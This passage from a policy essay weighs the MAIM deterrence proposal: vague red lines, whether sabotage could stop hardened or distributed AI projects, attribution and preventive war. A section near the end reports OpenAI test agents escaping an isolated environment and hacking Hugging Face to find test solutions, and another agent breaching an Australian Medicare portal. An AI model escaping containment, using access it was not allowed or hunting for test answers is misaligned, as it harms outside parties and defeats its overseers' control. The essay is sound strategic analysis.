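Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. They defend *strategic ambiguity*, in which a state deliberately leaves its rivals unsure exactly what would provoke it. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, yet no country has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" still constrain what people do. They describe tax law, which mostly avoids such words, as particularly fragile.

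Leaving the trigger for sabotage vague has advantages. Developers will look for loopholes in a precise rule, and a rule against "fully autonomous" development has an obvious one, which is to have an employee approve everything. A developer that doesn't know how much automation its rivals will tolerate might stop well short of the limit.

However, the power grid is a much easier case than AI research. A hacker who shuts down another country's electricity knows that this is hostile, and has nothing to gain from going halfway. AI companies gain from every step towards full automation, because each one makes their research faster or cheaper. If the threat is vague and a step doesn't trigger sabotage, they will reasonably conclude that the line is further on, which makes the next step easier to take.

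The legal comparison has a similar weakness. Courts decide what was reasonable after the event, and everyone else learns from their decisions what to expect next time. Nobody has yet sabotaged a recursion, so there are no precedents, and a decision after the event may come too late to matter.

Ambiguity also delays the state making the threat. The rival in the earlier example needed 14 weeks to respond, including 4 to decide. With a response window of 12 weeks, its attack would come too late. If it had decided beforehand exactly what it would attack, it could attack after 10 weeks, in time. With a window of a year, it would have time to debate what to attack, so ambiguity works best when progress is slow.

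A government can reduce this problem by keeping its public statements vague while its officials agree on a precise, secret list of developments that would trigger sabotage. The officials could then act quickly, while the developer would remain unsure what was on the list. This seems better than having no precise list at all, but the developer might still do something on the list that it would have avoided if it had known.

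Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to reduce such mistakes by talking to each other. Governments would start with a vague red line, then clarify in continuing discussions how they would respond to particular developments. A reply from the proposal's side, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests both official talks and unofficial ones between experts. Such talks are sensible and would make any regime of threats safer, but they would have to keep up with the technology. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. An agreement reached in February on what counted as ordinary use of AI would have needed renegotiating by August.

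The threat also has to reach everyone it is meant to deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key parties already believe in it, and that in any such regime someone won't hear about the threat. In the United States, that could be a company executive, who could start recursive self-improvement without asking the president. A threat that only the two governments understood might not stop the company.

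### Early lines and late lines

If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to support earlier lines. Earlier lines leave more time to respond and more room for error, but they also forbid development that is less dangerous and more useful.

The formula for the pace of research can show how sharp this trade-off might be. Suppose, as before, that superintelligence is five years of progress away at today's pace. A rival six months behind needs 14 weeks to respond and would risk a war only over a gap of three years' worth of progress. Suppose also that the share of research AI does without people rises by 25 percentage points every six months. The share that Claude "leads" rose about that fast, although people still supervise that work. The table assumes that research always goes as fast as the formula allows.

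| Share of research AI does alone at the red line | Pace at that point (today's = 1) | What a six-month lead becomes at that pace | Time left until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 year | 48 weeks |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 29 weeks |
| 85% | 6.7 | 3.3 years | 14 weeks |
| 90% | 10 | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 20 | 10 years | 5 weeks |

A red line at 50% gives the rival plenty of time to act but no good reason to risk a war. By 90% the rival has a good reason, but too little time is left. Only a line between about 83% and 85% gives it both enough time and a good reason, and the developer would pass through that range in about two weeks. No outsider could measure the share that precisely, and METR's experience suggests that insiders couldn't either.

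These numbers are a pessimistic illustration, since real research would be slower than the formula allows and the rival would have longer to act. The rival could also attack earlier if it was willing to act on a forecast. At 70% automation, it would have to argue that a gap of less than two years was about to grow much larger, and that this justified destroying a data centre where people still did almost a third of the research. Its own companies might well be working in the same way.

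## Whether sabotage could stop a hardened or distributed project

A rival that recognises a recursion in time and attacks must still do enough damage to stop the project. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis expects sabotage to slow an AI project rather than end it, and he doubts that the threat of delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world.

A delay can be enough, though, if it lasts longer than the builder's lead. Suppose the builder is six months ahead of a rival, and the rival's attack sets the builder back a year. The rival is then six months ahead, and the builder has lost its chance of a monopoly for the time being. But the builder then has a strong reason to attack the rival in return, so delays restrain the race only while each side can keep imposing them on the other. Russia is too far behind to overtake anyone, so sabotage would only gain it time.

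Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. By that standard, a delay of several years would be a success, but a few months probably wouldn't be enough.

### How long the damage would last

Saboteurs could interfere with a model's training, damage the chips or the equipment that powers and cools them, block the supply of new chips, or destroy whole buildings.

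Interference with training is the easiest kind of sabotage to undo. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice the problem long before training ended. They could then return to the last good saved copy and lose only the work done since. A rival that kept its access could interfere again. If it did so every twelve weeks and each episode set the project back three weeks, an 18-month project would take 24 months. That delay just meets Delaney's six-month standard for significant sabotage, but the rival would have to go undetected, or keep finding new ways in, for two years.

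Losing chips is worse, because somebody has to make new ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that research with a tenth of the chips goes at a sixth of the speed. If the same relationship holds for larger and smaller cuts, research speed is proportional to the 0.78 power of the share of chips left. The table applies this to a project that has 12 months of work left and cannot replace lost chips.

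| Share of chips destroyed | Speed of research afterwards | Time to finish 12 months of work |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 91% | 13 months |
| 50% | 58% | 21 months |
| 75% | 34% | 35 months |
| 90% | 17% | 6 years |
| 99% | 3% | 36 years |

The AI Futures Project estimates that destroying half of a project's chips would delay it by roughly nine months, and that destroying 90% would delay it by roughly five years, with a range of three and a half to eight years. An attack could therefore cause a long delay without destroying every chip, provided that it destroyed most of them and the builder couldn't get more.

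The second condition is hard to meet, because a government could take chips from other companies at home or buy them abroad. To cause the longer delays in the table, a rival would probably also have to block the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do this for months or years.

### How exposed the buildings are

Hendrycks and colleagues count on today's data centres being easy to attack. Wildeford and Delaney reply that a developer could rebuild a ruined site or move its training to another one. Until 2026 nobody had bombed a large commercial data centre, so there was little evidence on either point.

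On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on the largest scale.

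Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a region can survive the loss of one. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and in April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took that whole region offline. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an early report, had described the disruption as local and limited, and reported progress with repairs in the UAE.

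Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon admitted in September that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* adds that more than six months after the attack, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each place.

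Hendrycks and colleagues therefore seem to be right that the buildings are vulnerable. Fire, water and the loss of power did much of the harm, and in Bahrain a near miss was enough to cause such damage. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders and don't protect against missiles. AI data centres are usually bigger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

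Wildeford and Delaney are also partly right, since most of Amazon's customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A bank that needs a small share of an ordinary data centre can find that capacity in Europe. A project that runs on hundreds of thousands of AI chips would find it much harder to move, because nobody keeps that many idle. But the customers who lost data had kept it in one place, and a developer can easily store copies of a model's weights in several, so the project would be less likely to lose its most valuable data.

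The attack is weaker evidence of whether the United States and China could do this to each other. The Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, the countries were already at war, and Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE alone. A rival would have to reach data centres deep inside a large country, probably in peacetime.

The strikes did frighten some investors. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but by September it had still not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the project. But Microsoft was still building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and it and Amazon both said they would open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. A government that wants superintelligence for itself can't move to a safer country as easily as a company can move its money.

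### Going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a site that takes two years above ground would take six to ten years underground. A state that started digging only when a recursion seemed close would finish too late to protect it. To finish in time, the state would have to start years earlier and guess how much power and cooling its chips would need.

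Burying an AI data centre would also add to its cost, which is already at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips. Since the Iranian strikes, UAE officials have nonetheless floated building underground and placing drone defences near their data centres.

A state might put only part of its computing underground. If it buried a tenth of its chips and lost all the rest, its project would continue at about a sixth of its former speed. That would be too slow to win a race against an undamaged rival, but if the two countries had wrecked each other's surface sites, the one with the bunker would be ahead.

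Even building a project inside a mountain may not protect it from a superpower. In June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain, using weapons designed for deeply buried targets. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The Pentagon later put it at one to two years, and nobody outside Iran could easily check either figure.

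Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption in Iran, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. The comparison also shows the limits of sabotage. Iran's buried programme was vulnerable, but one round of bombing did not end the conflict, and within nine months of it the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States have them, so a bunker in either country might be much safer than Fordow even if it were no stronger.

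### Hundreds of targets

Instead of putting its data centres underground, a state can rely on having too many for anyone to hit. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, March 2025) criticised MAIM partly on these grounds. Mazarr later restated the point, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

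The number seems about right for a whole country's AI industry. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites worldwide with an estimated 44% of global AI computing, up from the 15% of chips that Epoch had located in the count Koopmanschap and Barten used. Epoch started with large sites, so the remaining 56% is presumably spread across many more small ones. Anyone who wanted to destroy 90% of a leading country's chips would have to find and hit most of those too.

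But a rival could stop one project without destroying a country's whole AI industry. A recursion would probably begin inside a single company, on the few sites where it keeps most of its best chips. There would be hundreds of targets only if the government took over other companies' chips to keep the project going. It could, but reorganising that many data centres under attack would take time, which would give the attacker the delay it wanted. Also, Mazarr's objection is about missiles and bombs, while a cyberattack can reach many sites without a separate weapon for each.

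### Spreading one project across many sites

A project that is already running on many sites would not need to reorganise. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines distributed training as training across several distant pools of computing power, coordinated by one central body. The technique has advanced rapidly, mostly because developers cannot get enough electricity in any one place.

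Developers train a model by feeding it a batch of text, calculating how to adjust its weights so that it would have done better, and making that small adjustment. They repeat this many times with new batches. To spread the work across several sites, each site can process part of a batch and exchange its results with the others. All the sites then make the same adjustment before starting the next batch.

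Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example in which 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, use 10 gigawatts of power to train a model. Training adjusts the model about 1.8 million times. Finishing in 100 days leaves less than five seconds for each adjustment, and Epoch calculates that the sites could exchange their results in under a quarter of a second. Training would take at most five days longer than on a single campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

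Distance is therefore not much of an obstacle for a rich developer, although Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find enough power for them. More sites mean more permits, more complicated engineering and more links that can fail. Splitting a run across sites also gives little protection against sabotage, because every site has to wait for all the others at every step. Losing one would stall the whole run, at least until engineers had rearranged it.

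The method also needs extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years. But several small companies have trained models with billions of weights over the internet by having the sites communicate much less. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others.

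*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a newer version that no longer makes the sites wait. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and ignores any that have dropped out. A group that comes back copies the current state of the model from another group and rejoins.

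The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that one breaks about every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight independent groups, 88% of the computing time went into useful work, compared with 58% in a conventional run that could carry on without its broken parts. The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers have also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links far slower than those in Epoch's example. If a data centre fails, the run loses only the work that site has done since the last exchange.

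This is the best technical argument against MAIM, but the evidence has limits. The largest model in Google's paper had 9 billion weights, and the leading models are many times larger. The simulated failures were also scattered and short, whereas an attacker would try to disable several sites at once and keep them disabled. Spreading the work more thinly is also expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training on many small sites with slow connections costs about three times as much as training in one place.

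A recursion might be easier to spread across sites than a single training run. Developers appear to use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, and many small experiments can run independently at different sites. The AI systems that do the research are even easier to move, since each site needs only its own copy of the model.

Suppose a project runs on 23 equal sites, and a rival attacks all of them with a 90% chance of disabling each. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling every site is only 9%. On average, two or three sites would survive. But research on the surviving tenth of the chips would go at a sixth of its former speed, by the estimate in the table. Distributing a project makes it very hard to wipe out, but doesn't prevent a delay of years if the attacker can hit most of the sites.

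### Cyberattacks, scenarios and exercises

A cyberattack probably couldn't hit most of a project's chips. Stuxnet, the proposal's model for covert sabotage, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to Abecassis. Losing 11% of its chips would hardly slow a project, as the table shows. Abecassis expects AI hardware to be a harder target, because different organisations run it and its designs vary. Once operators realised their chips were being destroyed, they could switch off the power to the rest.

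Stuxnet is a single, early case, so it can't establish how well such attacks work. Its makers also wanted it to stay hidden, which may have limited the damage. An attacker willing to be discovered might do more damage, but would lose the main advantage of covert sabotage.

A builder can't easily protect a project against every kind of attack at once. A site with no outside connections is hard to hack, but a distributed project needs its sites to be in constant contact. Putting everything in one isolated place protects it against hackers but makes it a better target for missiles. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI project after China steals an American model. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has by then gathered much of its computing at one isolated and heavily guarded site.

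This would be a sensible choice for a builder that doubted its rival would ever use missiles. But if spying and cyberattack no longer worked, the rival would have to choose between bombing the site and doing nothing.

Abecassis has also seen sabotage fail in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides still make progress, but more slowly, and the situation is fairly stable. He had not yet encountered a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

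He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the designers and players already believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about how well it would work. They are more useful as evidence about behaviour. Players who knew the other side would sabotage them raced anyway, and if real leaders reason the same way, sabotage would slow the race without deterring it.

### How likely sabotage must be to succeed

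The players' choice makes sense if they expected sabotage to fail often enough. By the earlier calculation, a state does better to hold back only if p, the chance that rivals stop its project, is above V/(V + L), where V is the gain from success and L is the extra loss from being stopped. If V is 10 and L is 2, p must be above 10/12, or about 83%. If the rival has a 95% chance of attacking in time, the attack must work more than about 88% of the time. Nothing in the record of Stuxnet, Fordow or the Gulf suggests that a rival could count on that success rate against a superpower.

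Even an attack that is certain to work may not deter a builder if it only delays the project. Suppose the delay would cut the value of success from 10 to 5, because rivals would be closer behind, and repairs would cost 2. Going ahead would still be worth 3 more than holding back. The builder would hold back only if the delay were long enough to bring the project's value below the cost of the repairs.

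Hardening changes the calculation too. At p = 90%, going ahead offers a 10% chance of gaining 10 and a 90% chance of losing 2. That is worth 0.8 less than holding back, so the threat works. If the state can bring p down to 70% by spending 1 on protection, going ahead is worth 0.6 more than holding back, even after that expense. In this case, the state responds to the threat by protecting its project and going ahead.

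Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving in as by being sabotaged, which puts L close to zero. With L at 0.1, p has to be above 99%. Whether they are right depends largely on the red line. A state that respects a red line on recursion still has data centres to lose, and these cost $50 billion a gigawatt. A red line on large concentrations of chips, which MIRI would prefer, is the easiest to monitor but gives a state the least reason to obey, because obeying means giving up the data centres as well. In that case the objection is nearly correct.

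A rival can increase L by threatening punishment. If sabotage works only half the time, L has to be as large as V, so the punishment would have to be as bad as global dominance is good. Abecassis thinks MAIM would end up depending on such threats, which he considers much more dangerous than deterrence by denial. Strategists generally regard denial as more stable.

The formula assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome, and Abecassis notes that many don't. A cautious government might refuse a gamble that was favourable on average if it was likely to lose an enormous investment or start a war, which would help MAIM. But he adds that fear of a rival's superintelligence could make leaders accept risks they would normally avoid, and it is hard to say which tendency would be stronger.

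Hendrycks and Khoja would still consider the threat useful against a state that races anyway, because protecting the project is costly and reveals the state's intentions. They add that early sabotage may push the state towards methods less risky than a recursion.

A state that buried its data centres would have to build at a third to a fifth of its normal speed, and even a few months' delay might help if governments used the time to negotiate. This supports sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would prevent one. The slower project would also be harder to stop later, since its owner would have spent the extra time and money protecting it.

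The argument that fortification reveals a country's intentions is weaker, because since the attacks in the Gulf, any country with expensive data centres has had an ordinary reason to fortify them. The UAE was considering bunkers and drone defences because Iran had bombed it, and a rival that took these as signs of a bid for superintelligence would have been wrong.

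## Attribution of sabotage and of AI-run attacks

Nobody doubted that drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, or that Iran had sent them. Covert sabotage may leave both points unclear. *Attribution* means establishing who carried out an attack, and whether it was an attack at all. People who call sabotage of AI projects hard to attribute may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Did somebody sabotage the project, or did it fail by accident?
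2. If it was sabotage, which state was responsible?
3. If AI agents carried out the attack, did anyone order it?

A builder may be certain that an intruder wiped its files but not know who did it. It may also trace an attack to a particular company's computers without learning whether anyone there intended it.

### Accident or sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a saboteur benefits when the cause of a failure is unclear. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a developer whose model turns out badly may not suspect a hacker. They also suggest making chips fail more often, or disrupting the software that handles faulty ones.

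Engineers would notice some sabotage. In Google's simulated network of 1.2 million chips, about 3,300 would fail on an ordinary day. If the failures were independent, the daily total would rarely differ from that by more than about 120. Sabotage that raised the failure rate by a tenth would add about 330 failures a day, so engineers would soon know that something had changed. But they wouldn't know why, since a bad batch of chips or a cooling fault could have the same effect. A model that turned out worse than they had hoped would be even weaker evidence of sabotage, because nobody knows exactly how good it should have been. A government that expects sabotage might also blame a rival for an ordinary bug.

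### Which state was responsible

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, separate three questions about a cyberattack: whose system carried it out, who deployed that system and who commanded the deployment. Investigators can often answer only some of these. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. American prosecutors indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, partly because the attackers had reused code from earlier Russian operations. But there is no public record of who authorised the malware to spread by itself beyond Ukraine. Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence on Stuxnet strong, but no document has surfaced showing who approved the operation.

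These are standards for courts and tribunals. A government deciding how to respond needs only enough confidence to act, and it can use secret intelligence that it would not disclose in court.

Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make the culprit harder to identify, because it could imitate another country's coding style, communications and operating habits. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and warns that confident attribution may become impossible. That seems too strong, partly because investigators can use AI too. Malik and colleagues would want several independent clues that point to the same state, none enough alone, so a forger would have to fake all of them consistently.

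### Whether deterrence needs attribution

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a victim knows whom to retaliate against, and Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM is weaker because a victim of sabotage would lack this knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, so the prospect of the project failing can deter its builder even if the builder would never find out who was responsible.

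This is a good reply for deterrence by denial, because a builder deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how likely the project is to be stopped, not who would stop it. The chance of being stopped also rises with the number of rivals. If three rivals each have an independent 60% chance of disabling a project, it escapes all of them only about 6% of the time. A 94% chance of failure is enough to deter a state that values success at nine times the loss from failure, although no single rival could deter it alone. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a security fix that shuts out one rival may shut out the others. Each rival might also leave the dangerous work to somebody else.

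Weak attribution also helps the saboteur because a builder that can't tell who attacked it can't safely retaliate. If Wildeford and Delaney are right about attribution, this weakens their other objection, that fear of retaliation would stop a rival from attempting sabotage. The builder needs attribution more than the saboteur does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Such a commitment would deter only a saboteur who expected to be identified.

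The reply is incomplete, however, because a developer has to expect sabotage before it decides whether to build. Suppose a rival secretly ruins three training runs and the developer blames its own software each time. The developer will try to fix the software and train again, with no more fear of sabotage than before. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a rival can't make its readiness known through sabotage that nobody else detects.

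### Sabotage as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the builder that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. This warning depends heavily on attribution, because the builder has to realise that the damage was deliberate, work out who did it and understand what the attacker wants it to stop doing. If the chances of these are 60%, 70% and 80% in turn (again, invented numbers), the builder understands the whole warning only about a third of the time.

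How well an attack warns the builder depends on where it falls on the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage is the worst warning, because the attacker is safe only as long as the builder doesn't recognise it as sabotage.

An overt cyberattack on a data centre's power supply is plainly deliberate, but it could come from any of several countries. The builder would know that somebody objected, but not what they objected to. China might object only to fully automated research, while Russia might object to any project that would leave it further behind. If Russia was the attacker, giving up automated research to satisfy China would not stop the attacks.

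Physical attacks are usually easier to trace, as the strikes in the Gulf were. At the top of the escalation ladder, a state that threatens to destroy something unrelated to AI has to identify itself, because the builder has little reason to give in unless it knows who will carry out the threat and who can call it off.

A saboteur could avoid much of this by admitting the attack in private. A diplomat might describe details of the intrusion that only the attacker would know, and say what has to stop. If the public never heard of it, the builder's leaders would find it easier to back down. But the attacker would lose its deniability, and probably also its access, because engineers would look for the vulnerability and fix it. The attacker could instead delay the project secretly for as long as possible and confess later, but by then the builder might be much closer to superintelligence.

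### Framing somebody else

Even if a saboteur does not need to be identified, the victim will look for a culprit, and a third country can exploit this. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American project and make it look like China's work. If the United States responded by sabotaging a Chinese project, Russia would have slowed both countries ahead of it with one attack.

Easy forgery makes this more likely to work. Suppose American investigators are 80% sure that China attacked a project, and Russia is the only other suspect. They then find code in the style of a known Chinese unit. If Chinese hackers would leave such code half of the time, and Russian hackers would plant it only a tenth of the time, the investigators should now be about 95% sure that it was China. But if AI made forgery so easy that Russia would also plant the code half of the time, they should still be only 80% sure.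 A Chinese denial wouldn't help much, since China would probably deny the attack whether or not it was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply doesn't deal with attribution. A state can sabotage a project without the victim knowing who did it, but the victim needs to know that to respond sensibly, and a mistaken response could start a war.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the AI agents escaped through flaws in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test.

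On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and had notified law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its network on 19 July, but at first had no reason to connect it to the attack. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation.

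Identifying the likely source took a week from the end of the attack. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim in such cases can see what an agent did but not which account was running it, while the company that hosts the model has a record of every account but doesn't know which sessions to check. Here the two companies solved the problem by comparing their evidence. Even so, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face had to correct its statement about the role of third parties. An unknown outsider had set up one of the programs involved and given it the name of an established test.

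An earlier incident took far longer to become known. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later timeline, based on documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

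The government therefore learned of the intrusion twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for up to eight of those weeks, and for the other four it knew but didn't tell the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

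People then disagreed about whether it had been an attack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found archived code in which the website directed visitors to a part of the service that needed no password. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. But the agent seems to have done more than follow a link. In its email, which came out later, OpenAI described a model that had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, and had then read internal files and created a test file.

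In Malik and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's system acted and OpenAI deployed it, but nobody ordered the intrusions. The evidence that nobody ordered them comes largely from OpenAI's own records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent review of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July.

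The people in charge may be responsible even if they gave no orders. Under the test that Malik and colleagues apply, commanders are also responsible if they should have known the kind of thing a system would do and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. On 27 June a monitoring tool had caught OpenAI's agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call decided the test could go on.

### If a state were the attacker

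The delays of one week and twelve weeks are poor estimates of how long tracing a state's attack would take. It could take longer because a state would hide the kind of evidence that OpenAI volunteered. It could also take less time, because developers presumably watch a leading AI project more closely than Australia watched an old statistics portal, and a superpower may have spies inside the attacker's government. The Medicare case suggests that if a rival sabotaged a project as a warning and waited for an answer before escalating, it could lose twelve weeks of its response window before the builder knew about the attack.

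Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace AI agents. An authorised body acting for the victim, such as a law-enforcement agency, places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the model to search its records for that phrase. In their tests this worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade it, and they have another version for cases where the agent's operators do. The method might help against some state hackers, since a group that Anthropic suspects of working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model to spy on about thirty targets. But it doesn't cover attackers who run a model on their own computers or have the hosting company's cooperation. A state planning to sabotage a superpower's most important project would probably be able to do one of these.

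International law gives states some room to deny responsibility for attacks. A state is responsible for what its own military does, so it can't blame an AI agent that its cyber command deployed. But Malik and colleagues point out that a state is responsible for private attackers only if it had effective control of the operation, and the International Court of Justice has held that even paying them, equipping them and choosing their targets did not amount to effective control. If an American company's AI agents wrecked a Chinese data centre, the US government could correctly deny legal responsibility, but China might not believe it.

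The incidents of 2026 also make it easier to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. A government that had ordered an attack could now plausibly claim that an agent had got out of control. This could help a saboteur avoid retaliation, but it is another problem for one who wants to send a warning, because the target may trace the attack to the right country and still conclude that it was unintended.

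Denials are also weaker evidence when the people making them may not know what their own agents have done. On 17 July, four days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

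## Short warning and the temptation to strike first

A government that suspects a rival of starting a recursion and expects to have little time to respond may attack early on weak evidence, because better evidence could come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to encourage restraint, but with too little warning, the threat could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

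Political scientists call an attack *preventive* if a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, and *preemptive* if it believes its enemy is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND draws this distinction in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but most of the attacks they have in mind would be preventive by this definition.

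War harms both sides, so two governments that foresee a shift in power should be able to agree on a deal they both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fail. Suppose a declining state would get 50% of what is in dispute by fighting now, after subtracting its losses from the war. In ten years, its rival will be strong enough to leave it with 10%. Both might prefer a deal that gives the declining state 55% forever, but nothing would make the rising state keep that deal once it was strong, so the declining state fights while it still can.

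Superintelligence could be an extreme case of this problem. An American president might sincerely promise never to use it against China, but if it gave the United States a strategic monopoly, nobody could punish a later president for breaking the promise.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power this much between nuclear states. His essay in the same collection argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, or coerce it over anything vital. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly predicts that policymakers who see little advantage in being first will have less reason for secrecy or a rushed race. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

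The United States faced a smaller version of this choice in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy and his advisers considered attacking the Chinese programme, and in 1963 the American negotiator Averell Harriman tried to find out in Moscow whether the Soviet Union might cooperate, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its bomb on 16 October, although American analysts had estimated in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

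This restraint is only mildly encouraging. China's first test left the United States with an enormous nuclear advantage, so Washington lost little by being wrong about the date. A government that expected a recursion to end in a strategic monopoly could lose far more from the same mistake.

### How sure a state has to be

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival will come to dominate it unless somebody intervenes. Domination would cost the state D, and striking would cost it C, leaving retaliation aside for now. If strikes always work, striking is better than doing nothing whenever

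q × D > C.

If D is 100 and C is 20 (all the numbers here are invented), the state strikes once it is more than 20% confident that the rival is dangerous. At 20%, it still thinks the rival is four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. If its leaders regard domination as the end of their country and set D at 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%, and almost any advanced AI project becomes a target.

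Strikes can also fail. If s is the chance that a strike works, the condition becomes

q × s × D > C.

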